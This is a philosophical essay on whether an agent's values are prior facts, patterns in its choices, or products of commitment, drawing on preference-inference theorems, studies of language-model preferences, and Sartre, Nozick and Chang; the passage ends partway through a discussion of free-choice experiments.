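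One way to infer an agent's values is to find the simplest rule that fits all its choices. Another is to accept a simpler rule that misses some of them and treat those as errors. Suppose a man gives $50 to nine disaster appeals out of ten, and the appeal he ignores comes from a country he has never heard of. A rule that fits all ten cases is that he cares about disaster victims in countries he has heard of. A simpler rule is that he cares about disaster victims and made one mistake. The rules differ on whether he should give the next time an unfamiliar country asks for help.

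Hanson thinks most people endorse some simple patterns in their choices and reject some of their own acts that don't fit, which commits them to a theory of error. But he sees no principled place to stop between two extremes in deciding what counts as error. At one extreme, a person could embrace every accident that influenced her choices and accept whatever theory makes them consistent, however contrived. At the other, she could see herself as the product of natural selection among genes and ideas, take success in that selection as her core aim, and reject everything else about herself as noise. Hanson leans towards the second extreme.

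One of Hanson's readers answered with a choice between two futures. In one, a person's descendants are mouse-like rodents that aliens carry all over the galaxy. In the other, they are intelligent people, far fewer in number and confined to Earth. The rodents do much better by the standard of natural selection, but the reader expected Hanson to prefer the people. I think most of us would, including many who accept everything biologists say about our origins. So the simplest curve fitted to a person's history can miss something she cares about, and her own view of the curve has to count as evidence.

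Another reader thought that people choose how to extend their values, much as they choose whether to eat a piece of cake, and that there is nothing to discover. If he is right, the data don't fully determine a person's values, and only that person can decide the rest. This is closer to the commitment view.

### The last apple

Even when an agent makes no mistakes, the same movement can be a different act on different occasions. In another of Sen's apple examples, a guest politely declines the last apple in a basket but would have taken one if there had been two. Like the visitor who leaves when his host offers cocaine, he breaks the weak axiom without being unreasonable, because taking the only apple would deprive somebody else.

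An observer could again describe the options more finely, but there has to be a limit. If every change of menu creates new options, no option ever appears on two menus. Even a shopper who picks at random would then satisfy the axiom, so an observer couldn't use it to predict anything about choices of tea.

A defender of the pattern view can tell the observer to look at more of the guest's choices. If he also leaves the last biscuit and gives up the last seat on the bus, she can describe all these acts by supposing that he leaves the last of anything to others, which is shorter than listing his separate attitudes to apples, biscuits and seats. This applies Dennett's test, and the result is sensible. Sen's example is a serious problem for anyone who infers preferences from menus by a fixed rule, but much less of one for someone who looks for the best description of a person's conduct as a whole.

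### The planner and the reward

Dennett's test is less helpful if very different descriptions fit the same behavior and are about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that such descriptions always exist. They were studying how a machine might learn what people want from their behavior.

They give the observer far more information than any real observer has. She knows the agent's policy, which specifies what the agent would do in every possible situation, so she has nothing to gain from watching for longer. They then treat the policy as the joint product of two things. A reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the agent wants it. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. If π is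 the policy, then

p(R) = π

The observer knows the policy π and has to work out both the planner p and the reward function R. Without further assumptions, she can't rule out any reward function, because there is always a planner that ignores the rewards and produces π.

Consider an agent that always takes cake when it could have fruit. At least three accounts fit.

| Account of the agent | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | Planner |
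|---|---|---|---|
| Rational and likes cake | 1 | 0 | Take the option with the highest reward |
| Perversely irrational and likes fruit | −1 | 0 | Take the option with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Take cake whatever the rewards are |

Since the agent takes cake on every account, no experiment that offers it desserts can tell them apart.

Most people would reply that the first account is simpler, and that we should prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which here is the length of the shortest program that generates both a planner and a reward function. Suppose the shortest program for a person's whole policy is a million bits long. A program that generates a planner and reward function fitting her policy can't be much shorter, because adding the short instruction "apply this planner to this reward function" would turn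 it into a program for the policy.

The three kinds of account in the table are only slightly longer than the shortest possible account. The one that makes her indifferent adds "do this whatever the rewards are" to the policy. The one that makes her perfectly rational adds an instruction that gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and another to take the highest reward. To make her perfectly perverse, the 1 becomes -1 and she takes the lowest reward instead. If each instruction takes 100 bits, each account is at most a few hundred bits longer than the shortest.

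We can reverse all the rewards in any account of what a person wants and where she goes wrong, even the most sensible one. If the planner reverses them back before using them, her behaviour stays the same and the program grows by only a few bits. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish what she wants from its exact opposite.

The rational account is sensible in the cake example, but usually not for a real person, because it treats everything she does as exactly what she wants. On that account, the woman on the sofa wants to be there, and a man who misses his train wanted to miss it. Armstrong and Mindermann make this objection to revealed preference. They think revealed preference is often an acceptable approximation, but that failing to achieve a goal doesn't show that someone wanted to fail.

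They also argue, without claiming to prove it, that a sensible account of a human being is longer than the misleading ones. It has to specify how far each bias distorts each choice. For example, an irrelevant number apparently influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The account also has to settle what counts as a mistake, which people disagree about. When the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about Allais's lotteries in 1974, they disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The policy doesn't contain the information needed to settle such disputes.

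The result depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the sensible account is a single symbol, and therefore the simplest, but this does little to solve the problem because the language would have the right answer built in. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that any reasonable language can express their few instructions briefly, but they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

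Someone who has to serve the agent dessert might have no idea whether it likes cake or fruit. If she serves cake every day and it likes fruit, she has made the worst possible choice. Alternating between the two limits the damage to half the maximum, which is the best she can guarantee without knowing more.

### Telling liking from disliking

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, yet people often agree about one another's desires and mistakes, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind. The assumption that agents tend to get what they want, within limits, is enough to rule out the perverse fruit lover.

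It does not specify how large the limits are. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses stronger assumptions. It specifies a utility function for a language model and particular ways the model's decisions can depart from it, such as a tendency to repeat earlier moves and a limit on how far ahead it plans. The study infers preferences from strategic interactions and compares them with the results of ten standard choice tests. However, if the model makes a kind of error that the study does not include, the error may be counted as a preference.

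Someone who believes in prior facts will treat these assumptions as a guide to what an agent really wants, and will allow that a perversely irrational agent could exist and fool us. A defender of the pattern view can say that to like cake just is to behave in a way that makes most sense if one likes cake and is fairly reasonable. On this account, the supposed fruit lover who perversely chooses cake is a cake lover who has been misdescribed. This is a good reply, but it relies on the observer's standard of what makes sense, so the values are no longer in the choices alone.

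Another remedy is to look inside the agent, which the theorem does not allow for. Suppose the cake eater is a machine. An engineer opens it and finds that it stores a 1 for cake and a 0 for fruit, and has a circuit that picks the larger number. When she swaps the numbers, it takes fruit. This is good evidence against indifference. But a sceptic can say that the numbers measure dislike and that the circuit picks whatever the machine dislikes more. To answer him, the engineer has to know what else the numbers do, such as whether the machine works harder when it expects the food with the larger number. With people she would have more evidence, including smiles, complaints and what they say about dessert. All this can support the view that values are patterns in everything about an agent, but not the view that they are patterns in its choices alone.

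Dennett also replies that two observers might attribute different beliefs and desires to the same person, each dismissing different parts of her conduct as noise, and that there may be no deeper fact that makes one of them right. Perhaps the woman cares a great deal about fitness and has little self-control, or cares about it moderately and has more. If both descriptions predict her runs equally well, it is not absurd to say that there is nothing further to know. That is much harder to say about whether someone loves or hates cake. So Dennett's tolerance of rival descriptions becomes attractive only after some assumption of rationality has reduced their number.

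### Choices made by language models

Researchers have recently looked for values in the choices of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They can ask the same model thousands of questions, which is rarely possible with a person, and can sometimes inspect its internal workings.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a fall in global poverty. They showed 23 models pairs of these and asked which each would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked each question in both orders, so that a model that always answers "A" counts as indifferent. They then fitted a utility function in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x):

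P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between two utilities into a probability. If x's utility is one unit higher than y's and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76 percent of the time.

The utilities fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time. Among the disturbing results, the utilities of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

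Mazeika and colleagues also trained simple programs, called linear probes, to predict the utilities from a model's internal activity. In larger models, the probes did almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to its choices. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer lacks this kind of evidence about mechanism. But a probe shows only that the information is present. To show that the model uses that information to choose, researchers would have to change the activity and see whether the choices change, as the engineer did with the cake machine.

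Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, doubted that answers of this kind reveal stable preferences. They asked five models 180 opinion-survey questions, then reversed the order of the possible answers or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the populations of different countries, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

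Khan and colleagues then returned to the comparisons of lives in different countries. On a four-point scale that forced GPT-4o to favour one side, the model ranked some countries above others. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" for every pair, and all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Mazeika and colleagues also tested their utilities by translating the questions, introducing typing errors, and changing the wording and option labels. The utilities barely changed, but every version still forced a choice. Khan and colleagues changed which answers the model could choose, which is closer to adding a second apple to the basket. A neutral answer also has more than one possible explanation. A mother may sincerely say she has no favourite child and still phone the eldest most often. GPT-4o might be indifferent between countries,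 or its training might have taught it to give the neutral answer whenever one is available.

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) found that the effect of letting models give neutral answers depends on which questions allow them. The study ranked 16 values, including truthfulness and privacy, twice for each of 24 models, once from its answers to abstract questions about the values and once from its decisions in 3,000 dilemmas. When both sets of questions forced a choice, the two rankings for Llama 3.1 405B had a correlation of about 0.2. This rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions only. When the dilemmas allowed these answers too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. However, the rankings excluded neutral answers, so some of these later rankings were based on few decisive choices.

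Other recent studies suggest that the patterns are real but inconsistent. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) gives some support to *Utility Engineering*'s finding about cycles. It compared 20 models and found fewer cycles in the more capable ones, with a correlation of −0.67, which weakened to −0.60 after excluding models that strongly favoured options in a particular position. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) tested eight models on six kinds of trade-off and found that choices varied reliably with the intensity of the scenario in only 23 of the 48 combinations. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that models may also rank countries differently when assigned different working roles.

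Inconsistent answers alone are not evidence that an agent lacks a ranking. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that people also answer the same question differently on different occasions without being irrational, so an observer needs some standard for how lopsided the answers must be before she attributes a preference. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses a more precise test. Suppose a model picks A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent of the time. If it has a single ranking and its answers vary only through random noise, it should pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time. Every model in the study broke this rule by more than a single ranking with such noise could explain. The answers would be better explained by a model that switches among a few rankings. A defender of the pattern view can easily accept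 this, since a person's conduct may also show several conflicting patterns.

A more serious difficulty is that the patterns can be narrow. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and correctly predicted 94.4 percent of the choices left out of the fitting. They then gave the models writing tasks and told them that if their work won a competition, a sponsor would bring about a certain outcome, which the model ranked either high or low. A panel of other models judged the work without being told which kind of outcome it was for. Work done for preferred outcomes won 51.2 percent of the decided comparisons, no better than chance.

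The models could have done better work, since what they produced when Zhou and Ackerman simply urged them to make an effort won 76.8 percent of the time. The sponsor also made some difference. Work that would benefit a harmful cause won only 40.5 percent of the time against work with no cause attached. By Dennett's test, there is a real pattern in the models' answers to paired questions. But the woman who values fitness runs, swims and renews her resolutions, and her value explains all of these together. Zhou and Ackerman looked for a second kind of conduct that the models' utilities would help to predict, and did not find one.

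## Values as made by choosing

In some of the cases so far, nothing about a person settles what they value. Clara could have extended her idea of honesty in more than one direction, and SuperReasoner, despite all his knowledge, has no ranking of cake and fruit. On the commitment view, a person in this position can settle the matter by choosing, which gives them a value they didn't have before.

### The student and his mother

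Jean-Paul Sartre gave the best-known example in a lecture in 1945. A student had come to him for advice during the German occupation of France. The student's elder brother had died in the fighting of 1940, his parents were on bad terms, and he lived with his mother and was her only comfort. He could stay, which would certainly help her, or he could try to reach England and join the Free French to fight Germany. If he left, he might end up in a Spanish camp or behind a desk, but he would be trying to serve a whole nation.

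Sartre argued that the student couldn't decide by appealing to any of his principles. The Christian duty to love one's neighbour didn't help, because his mother and his fellow citizens were all his neighbours. He couldn't rely on his feelings either. He might think he should stay if he loved his mother enough, but Sartre held that only staying could establish that he loved her that much. So Sartre told him that he was free and had to choose.

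A defender of the prior-fact view can reply that the student's love for his mother had a certain strength all along, and that staying would only have revealed it. His years at home were already some evidence of its strength, but they showed at most that he loved her a great deal, not how that love compared with a duty he had never faced before. Sartre can say there was no such comparison to discover.

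Ruth Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017) interprets Sartre as denying that there are any reasons or values at all before choice. That view is hard to reconcile with the distress of Sartre's student, who is torn because he already cares about his mother and about France. If he could create all his values by choosing, he could escape the dilemma by choosing to stop valuing one or the other. The example better supports a more modest claim, that his existing values leave the decision open and his choice settles it.

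### Weights that a decision assigns

In 1981 the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a way a choice could do this. The philosopher Selim Berker explains in a course handout, *Nozick on Free Will and Tracking Value* (2019), that Nozick was worried about free will. If earlier causes fix everything people do, or if their acts are random, a person seems to be only a place where things happen and never the origin of anything.

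Nozick suggested that reasons don't come with precise weights. The student's mother needs him, and France needs soldiers. Both are reasons whether he likes it or not, but before he decides, there may be no fact about which weighs more. In deciding, he gives them weights that are inexact but definite enough for one option to have more in its favour.

The weights also set a precedent for later decisions. Suppose the student stays, and a year later a friend asks him to spend six months carrying messages for the Resistance. He has already given his mother's need more weight than the war, so he doesn't face this question from scratch. Like a judge, he might depart from the precedent if he finds a relevant difference, such as an improvement in his mother's health. Precedent makes assigning weights more than a way of breaking a tie, because one choice can then guide what he does for years, as we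 expect a value to do.

Nozick argued that such decisions aren't random, because no fixed probabilities govern what the person will choose. He also argued that they needn't be arbitrary, because they can be self-subsuming. A decision is self-subsuming if the weights it assigns support a general principle that requires both the act and the assigning of those weights. Suppose the student stays with his mother on the principle that he should favour the people who depend on him whenever his reasons leave a question open. His reasons also leave open how much weight to give his mother's need, so the principle his decision establishes applies to that question too and requires him to give her need a lot of weight.

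But he could have decided to go to England in the same way. If he had adopted the principle of favouring the larger cause whenever his reasons left a question open, it would have required him both to go and to give France more weight. The two decisions support themselves equally well, so that support can't show which was right. Nozick doubted that being self-subsuming was enough to make a decision non-arbitrary and, according to Berker, eventually rejected the proposal.

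Berker also questions what causes the student to stay. If his mother's need causes him to stay, then nobody can act freely on a false belief, since a need that doesn't exist can't cause anything. If his acceptance of her need as a reason causes him to stay, then either that acceptance has no cause, which is mysterious, or it has causes of its own, which raise the question of his freedom again.

This is mostly a problem about free will, and the commitment view can survive it. A court's ruling can create law even if someone who knew the judge well could have predicted it. Similarly, the student's decision to stay could give his mother's need a weight it didn't have before, even if earlier causes, such as a bad night's sleep, made that decision inevitable. The view requires only that his earlier values didn't settle the matter, though it has more difficulty answering the charge that his choice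 was arbitrary.

### Options on a par

Chang's version of the commitment view starts from choices where each option is better in some ways and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. One of her examples is a choice between law and philosophy. Suppose Leila, a new graduate, would have financial security as a lawyer and intellectual excitement as a philosopher. After careful thought, she judges that neither career would be better for her.

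It is tempting to conclude that the careers are equally good. Chang's small-improvement argument is meant to show that this doesn't follow:

1. Neither law nor philosophy is the better career for Leila.
2. Law with an extra $2,000 a year is better for her than law without it.
3. Law with the extra $2,000 is still not better for her than philosophy.
4. If law and philosophy were equally good, anything better than law would also be better than philosophy, and step 3 would be false.

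So law is neither better than philosophy, nor worse, nor equally good. If Leila's preferences follow these judgements, no utility function can represent them. A function that gave the two careers the same number would have to give law with the raise a higher number than philosophy, but she doesn't judge it to be better. In the terms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, her preferences are incomplete.

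Chang denies that the careers are incomparable, because she thinks no choice between incomparable things can be rational, and people do seem to choose careers rationally. She proposes that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. She distinguishes these relations by whether two things differ in value and whether the difference favours one of them.

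| How A compares with B | Does the difference favour one of them? | Is the difference more than zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Yes, A | Yes |
| Worse | Yes, B | Yes |
| Equally good | No | No |
| On a par | No | Yes |

Things can be on a par when they are very different in kind but fall in roughly the same range of overall value. For example, two essays may both deserve a B, one because it is original but poorly developed, the other because it is sound but dull. Tossing a coin is reasonable when options are equally good, but Chang thinks it would be irrational for Leila to choose her career that way.

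The most natural objection is that Leila just doesn't know which career is better. If she is very unsure, a small raise won't remove her doubts, even if philosophy would in fact suit her much better. Chang replies with a case in which ignorance seems less likely. Someone choosing between lemon sorbet and apple pie only has to decide which tastes better to her right now, and her own judgement of that is close to final. She may find that neither tastes better, that whipped cream improves the pie, and that the improved pie still doesn't taste better than the sorbet. If so, the same could be true of careers.

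Leila's ignorance about her future is real, and the dessert example doesn't rule out that it makes her choice hard. People's authority over their own tastes may also be weaker than Chang assumes. In the experiment with the unpleasant noise, an irrelevant number influenced the price people put on hearing the noise again, even though they had just heard it.

Other philosophers think that in such cases it is indeterminate which option is better, much as it can be indeterminate whether a man is bald. Chang objects that people could then resolve any hard choice arbitrarily, and it would no longer be hard. The commitment view in general doesn't depend on who is right, because on either account Leila has no fact to discover about which career is better. If one were better and she didn't know it, she could only discover or miss that fact.

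### Reasons that a person creates

Chang (2013), in *Grounding practical normativity*, distinguishes two kinds of reasons by what makes them reasons. "Given" reasons depend on facts about what is valuable, or on what a person happens to want. "Will-based" reasons are reasons because the person wills them to be. Chang calls her view hybrid voluntarism because it allows for both kinds.

Leila's given reasons leave law and philosophy on a par. She then commits herself to intellectual excitement by willing that it count as a reason for her. Chang distinguishes this from believing that it matters, wanting it, or deciding to pursue it. Intellectual excitement was already a given reason to choose philosophy, and now it is a will-based one too. With both kinds of reason counted, she may now have most reason to become a philosopher. Her friend Tom, whose given reasons are the same, commits himself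 to financial security and may have most reason to become a lawyer. A third graduate drifts into law because it is easy and will please her parents. Chang doesn't think this is irrational, but drifting creates no new reason.

Chang (2020), in *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, compares making something a reason by willing it to inventing a word. If someone stipulates that "vallume" means beautiful light that is hidden, the stipulation is enough to give the word that meaning. Promises work differently, according to Chang (2013), in *Commitment, Reasons, and the Will*. A person who promises to help a friend move has a reason to help because the promise brings her under an existing norm that people should keep their promises. But when two people commit themselves to each other in love, Chang thinks the commitment itself is the source of their special reasons.

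The view has the advantage of explaining some disagreements. Chang imagines that reasonable people disagree about whether Jane has most reason to become a painter or a banker. If all reasons are given, at least one of these people is mistaken, and there may be no explanation of why one career has more in its favour. Chang suggests that each person is imagining what they would commit to in Jane's place. She also argues that if all reasons were given, rational people could only discover what to do and comply. The idea that we have a larger part in our own lives is attractive, but its appeal is weak evidence for it.

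A reason that affects a single choice is not yet a value. But if Leila stands behind intellectual excitement for years, and it guides what she reads and whom she works with, she seems to have made it one of her values. This creates some difficulty for the pattern view, because Tom and the drifter both become lawyers, yet Chang thinks only Tom has made financial security a reason of this kind for himself. A defender of the pattern view can answer that their later choices would differ. For instance, if a firm offered more interesting work but no job security, Tom would probably refuse, while the drifter would do whatever was easiest.

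Chang's account of Jane makes this answer more tempting. Chang says that Jane might sincerely think of herself as an artist while her will is behind financial security, as her actions show when her given reasons run out. So people can commit themselves without knowing it. But it is then unclear what distinguishes Jane's commitment from a liking for security that she has had since childhood, because an observer who sees only her choices can't tell whether she created the concern or always had it. The case for will-based reasons is stronger where someone commits herself knowingly, as Leila does.

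### Whether choosing can justify anything

Christine Korsgaard holds that people constitute themselves as agents through what they will, and she traces all practical reasons to the will. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that if willing creates reasons, people could seemingly justify anything by choosing it. His example was a Mafioso who wills himself reasons to shoot a rival in the kneecaps.

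Chang answers that given reasons limit what the will can do. If they favour one option, no commitment can reverse that or even produce a tie. The Mafioso has most reason not to shoot, however firmly he commits himself to shooting. Similarly, suppose someone receives a bonus and her given reasons favour giving it to Oxfam over buying a faster laptop, though by no definite amount. She can narrow the gap by committing herself to the laptop, but she should still give the money away.

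This limit deals with the worst cases, though the Mafioso now has slightly more reason to shoot than he had before. Chang accepts this because it takes little to have some reason to do a thing. The limit also doesn't help when both options are permissible. Schaab (2019), in *Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint*, imagines that Jane becomes a banker rather than a painter because she has committed herself to disappointing poor people who apply for loans. The two careers are on a par, so Chang's limit doesn't stop this nasty commitment from deciding the matter.

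A deeper version of the objection is that a choice can't justify itself. Suppose Leila's given reasons run out and she commits herself to excitement rather than security. If she has a reason for that commitment, her given reasons hadn't run out. If she has none, the new reason that her commitment creates seems to rest on nothing.

Chang thinks there can be given reasons for Leila to make a commitment, since it may be better to take charge of her life than to leave it to a coin toss. But no reason guides her in committing to one thing over the other, and Chang thinks it makes no sense to ask for one. She compares this to asking what reason someone has to flinch rather than laugh when startled. She admits the comparison is imperfect, because people commit themselves intentionally. The two also differ because Leila's commitment is supposed to have some authority over what she does next year,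 and a flinch has none.

Nozick hoped to show that the final step is not arbitrary, whereas Chang accepts that nothing guides it. Her position seems more stable, provided we don't expect too much of a commitment. Leila had good enough reasons for either career, so philosophy was a sensible choice even without her commitment. But she hasn't learned that excitement matters more than security, and she would have no grounds for telling Tom that he chose badly. A commitment could therefore explain how she came to have a value without showing that the value was better than its rival.

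### Breaking a commitment and dropping it

In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), Sartre describes a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop. When he comes near the gaming table the next day, he hopes his resolution will stop him from playing. He remembers it well, but it does not bind him. It has become a fact about his past, and to stay away from the table he has to resolve again.

The gambler's experience doesn't by itself show that his resolution has lapsed. A man may feel no pull from a debt and still owe the money. But Chang's view seems to imply that the resolution could lapse very easily. *Hard Choices* allows that a person can undo a commitment "even in the next moment" if she finds she can no longer stand behind it. If the gambler's resolution did lapse, he would still have his given reasons to stop, since gambling away his savings is presumably a bad idea anyway. A case in which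 only the commitment settles the choice is more revealing. Suppose that for the woman who means to run, an evening run and an evening at home are on a par, and she commits to running. At seven she stays on the sofa. Has she broken her commitment or dropped it?

Chang has several replies. Her comparison with an invented word suggests that a commitment holds until the person replaces it. Someone who uses "vallume" to mean something else without first stipulating a new meaning makes a mistake, and Chang thinks a person who neglects a reason she has created is likewise open to rational criticism. Commitments also have consequences that are harder to undo. Someone who commits to a partner may marry him and later owe him alimony. Finally, Chang suggests in a footnote that a person who willed something different every minute until she died might not be unified enough to count as an agent.

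These replies don't fully settle the woman's case. She has made no promise that outlasts her commitment, and changing her mind at seven is much less extreme than changing it every minute. The comparison with words is more helpful, but with words it is clear what counts as a new stipulation. Schaab argues that Chang has no comparable way to separate dropping a commitment from acting against it. If the woman drops her commitment simply by deciding to stay in, she can never fail to keep it, and so it gives her no real guidance.

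Schaab proposes instead that committing oneself means holding oneself accountable. He borrows the idea from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who imagines Arnold standing on Bella's foot. Arnold has a reason to move because he is hurting Bella, and another because she is entitled to demand that he move. The demand ends if she says she doesn't mind, but not if he merely ignores her. Schaab thinks that a person who commits herself makes this kind of demand on herself and so has an obligation to herself. She can release herself from it, but not just by failing to act on it.

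As evidence, Schaab points out that people usually blame themselves when they fail to keep a commitment. If the woman who means to run stays home and feels guilty all evening, she still holds herself to the resolution and has broken it. If she thinks calmly that running isn't for her and feels no guilt the next day, she has probably dropped it. She could therefore break a resolution most nights and still hold it for years. Guilt is an imperfect test because it can outlast a commitment, as when a man who gave up his religion long ago still feels guilty about missing church.

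Schaab also argues that, on his account, nobody can create a reason to enslave someone, because an enslaver denies the other person's equal standing to make demands, and making demands on anyone presupposes that standing. He expects similar limits to rule out Jane's wish to disappoint the poor. But calling every commitment an obligation seems too strong. Chang allows that people can commit themselves even to wearing their hair short. If such a person lets her hair grow without first releasing herself from the commitment, Schaab's account implies that she has wronged herself, at least slightly, which is hard to believe.

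Schaab's account faces a further problem in explaining what values are, because an obligation can survive after a person stops caring. A man might hold himself to finishing a doctorate, and blame himself for idle afternoons, long after philosophy has stopped meaning anything to him. He still has a commitment in Schaab's sense, but it would be odd to say that he still values philosophy for its own sake. Schaab therefore explains how a past choice can bind someone better than he explains how it can create a value. Chang ties commitment more closely to valuing, since on her account the man must continue to stand behind philosophy, but this also makes it harder for her to explain how he could fail to live up to his commitment.

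### Reading a goal into one's own past

Nozick and Chang describe what a choice can create, whereas Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about AI alignment, hypothesises about how people acquire many of their values. In *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?*, he suggests that people treat their past behaviour as the work of a coherent agent, infer what that agent would have been trying to do, and adopt its goal. The goal is fictitious at first, because the earlier behaviour may have had no single aim, but it becomes real when the person starts to pursue it.

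The process begins with behaviour that doesn't depend on adopted goals. Babies turn away from pain, look at faces and copy the people around them. Later, a child who has helped a younger neighbour a few times, perhaps only because adults asked her to, may conclude that she is looking after him. She then looks after him more deliberately, which gives her more behaviour to interpret. People also read goals into the behaviour of parents and leaders, and adopt those goals.

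Armstrong and Mindermann showed that many goals can fit the same behaviour, so something has to explain why a person picks one of them. Benson-Tilsen leaves this open. One of his examples is that infants take a special interest in snakes, and many adults fear them. Perhaps people notice their interest and conclude that snakes are dangerous. But this doesn't explain why they don't conclude that snakes are good to eat, or why they don't grow up afraid of faces, which also especially interest infants. Without an explanation, the hypothesis can fit almost any value after the fact.

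People who have agreed to display a small sign are more likely to agree later to a large, ugly one with a similar message. Someone who only wants to look good to others might also agree, but would have less reason to continue when nobody is watching. Benson-Tilsen's hypothesis predicts that people who have adopted the goal behind the signs will act on it in private too. He distinguishes this from the ordinary process of getting better at something. A woman who announces that she wants to learn the piano and then improves had the goal before most of the behaviour and didn't read it into her past.

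Some evidence counts against the view that people make their values by choosing. People who have done something good sometimes feel free to do something worse afterwards, which psychologists call moral licensing. On this view, someone who gives to charity, concludes that she is generous and adopts generosity as a goal should give more readily the next time. Benson-Tilsen mentions licensing as a complication. His view would be weakened if licensing were the usual result, or if the effects of past behaviour disappeared in private. He also accepts that simpler mechanisms could explain some of his examples. People who keep putting money into a failing project may just be following an old plan, without having decided that the project matters.

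A fairer test would separate the goal a person reads into her behaviour from whatever caused it. Researchers could ask volunteers to clear litter from a park, and lead half of them to see this as caring for wildlife and the other half as helping their neighbours. A month later, and in private, each volunteer could divide a sum of money between a bird charity and a community centre. If Benson-Tilsen is right, the two groups should divide it differently, although they did the same work. (The psychologist Daryl Bem's theory of self-perception is similar, and psychologists have tested it in many experiments.)

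Even if the hypothesis is true, it doesn't tell us what a value is. Once the child has adopted the goal of looking after her neighbour, a defender of the prior-fact view can say that a new fact about her explains what she does next, while a defender of the pattern view can say that a loose pattern in her conduct has become tighter. The process also doesn't have to involve a choice of the kind Chang describes, since the child may simply find that she cares. But it could help explain why Leila committed herself to one thing over another. Perhaps she remembered how often she had stayed up late arguing about philosophy, and this could have caused her to commit herself to excitement even if it gave her no further reason to.

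The hypothesis also changes the role of precedent. Nozick's student sets a precedent by deciding how much his mother's need should weigh. On Benson-Tilsen's account, something a person did for no particular reason can become a precedent years later because of how she interprets it.

In a later essay, *Ah Motiva 2*, Benson-Tilsen argues that many parts of the mind together make up a human value, rather than a single item such as a plan or a concept. For example, a woman's friendship with someone includes noticing him in a crowd, remembering what he finds funny, and missing him when she does things they used to do together. If the friendship fades, any of these can help revive it. Benson-Tilsen now calls the habit of reading goals into one's past a "metavalue", meaning a value that creates or changes other values.

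If this is right, a single act of will can't do everything that Sartre's advice to the student suggests. The morning after Leila commits herself to philosophy, she may have a new reason, but she still notices, remembers and misses much the same things as the day before. It may take years of reading and argument before philosophy matters to her in the way that an old friend does. Benson-Tilsen does allow that a note alone might be enough to preserve a value, if a person wrote down that someone was a good friend and later trusted the note. This wouldn't help the gambler, who remembers his resolution clearly but no longer trusts it at the table.

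## Experiments on whether choosing changes what people value

If Benson-Tilsen is right that people read goals into their past behaviour, even a trivial choice might affect what they like afterwards. The psychologist Jack Brehm ran the first experiment on this in 1956, and psychologists still disagree about what such experiments measure.

### Rating, choosing and rating again

In Brehm's design, which psychologists call the free-choice paradigm, a person rates or ranks a set of items, chooses between two that she placed close together, and then rates or ranks the whole set again. Sharot and her colleagues (2010) explain that people rate the item they picked higher than they did at first and the item they turned down lower, an effect called the spreading of alternatives. For example, a woman might rank a Monet poster seventh out of fifteen and a Kandinsky ninth, then choose the Monet. If she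 then ranks the Monet fifth and the Kandinsky tenth, the spread is three, because the Monet has risen two places and the Kandinsky has fallen one.

Lee and Holyoak (2023) note that researchers have commonly interpreted spreading as a way of reducing cognitive dissonance, Leon Festinger's 1957 term for the discomfort people feel when their thoughts and actions conflict. Whatever the woman liked about the Kandinsky conflicts with her having turned it down, so she feels better if she comes to like it less.

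Daryl Bem's theory of self-perception explains such changes without appealing to discomfort. He thought that people learn about their own attitudes partly as an outsider would, by noticing what they do. The woman sees that she took the Monet and concludes that she must like it more than she had thought. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) say in *Kernels of Selfhood* that researchers have linked such attitude changes both to discomfort and to active self-perception, so each theory may be right about some cases.

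If Festinger is right, the woman now likes the Monet more because she chose it. That gives some support to the commitment view, although she never decided to like it more. Bem's theory is harder to classify. The woman might be discovering a liking she already had, as the prior-fact view would suggest, or she might acquire the liking by concluding that she has it.

### How fixed tastes can produce a spread

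In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen argued that Brehm's design would find spreading even if choosing did not change anyone's preferences, because people's ratings only roughly measure what they like and their choices give further information about it.

Suppose 200 people rate two posters, A and B, out of 10. Half of them like A at a level of 6 and B at 4, and the other half the reverse. These tastes never change, but each rating is randomly one point too high or too low. The experimenter keeps only the people who rate both posters 5, about 25 from each half. Each of them chooses the poster they like more and then rates both again. The experimenter doesn't select people by these second ratings, so the errors in them cancel out on average.

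| | First rating | Average second rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen poster | 5 | 6 |
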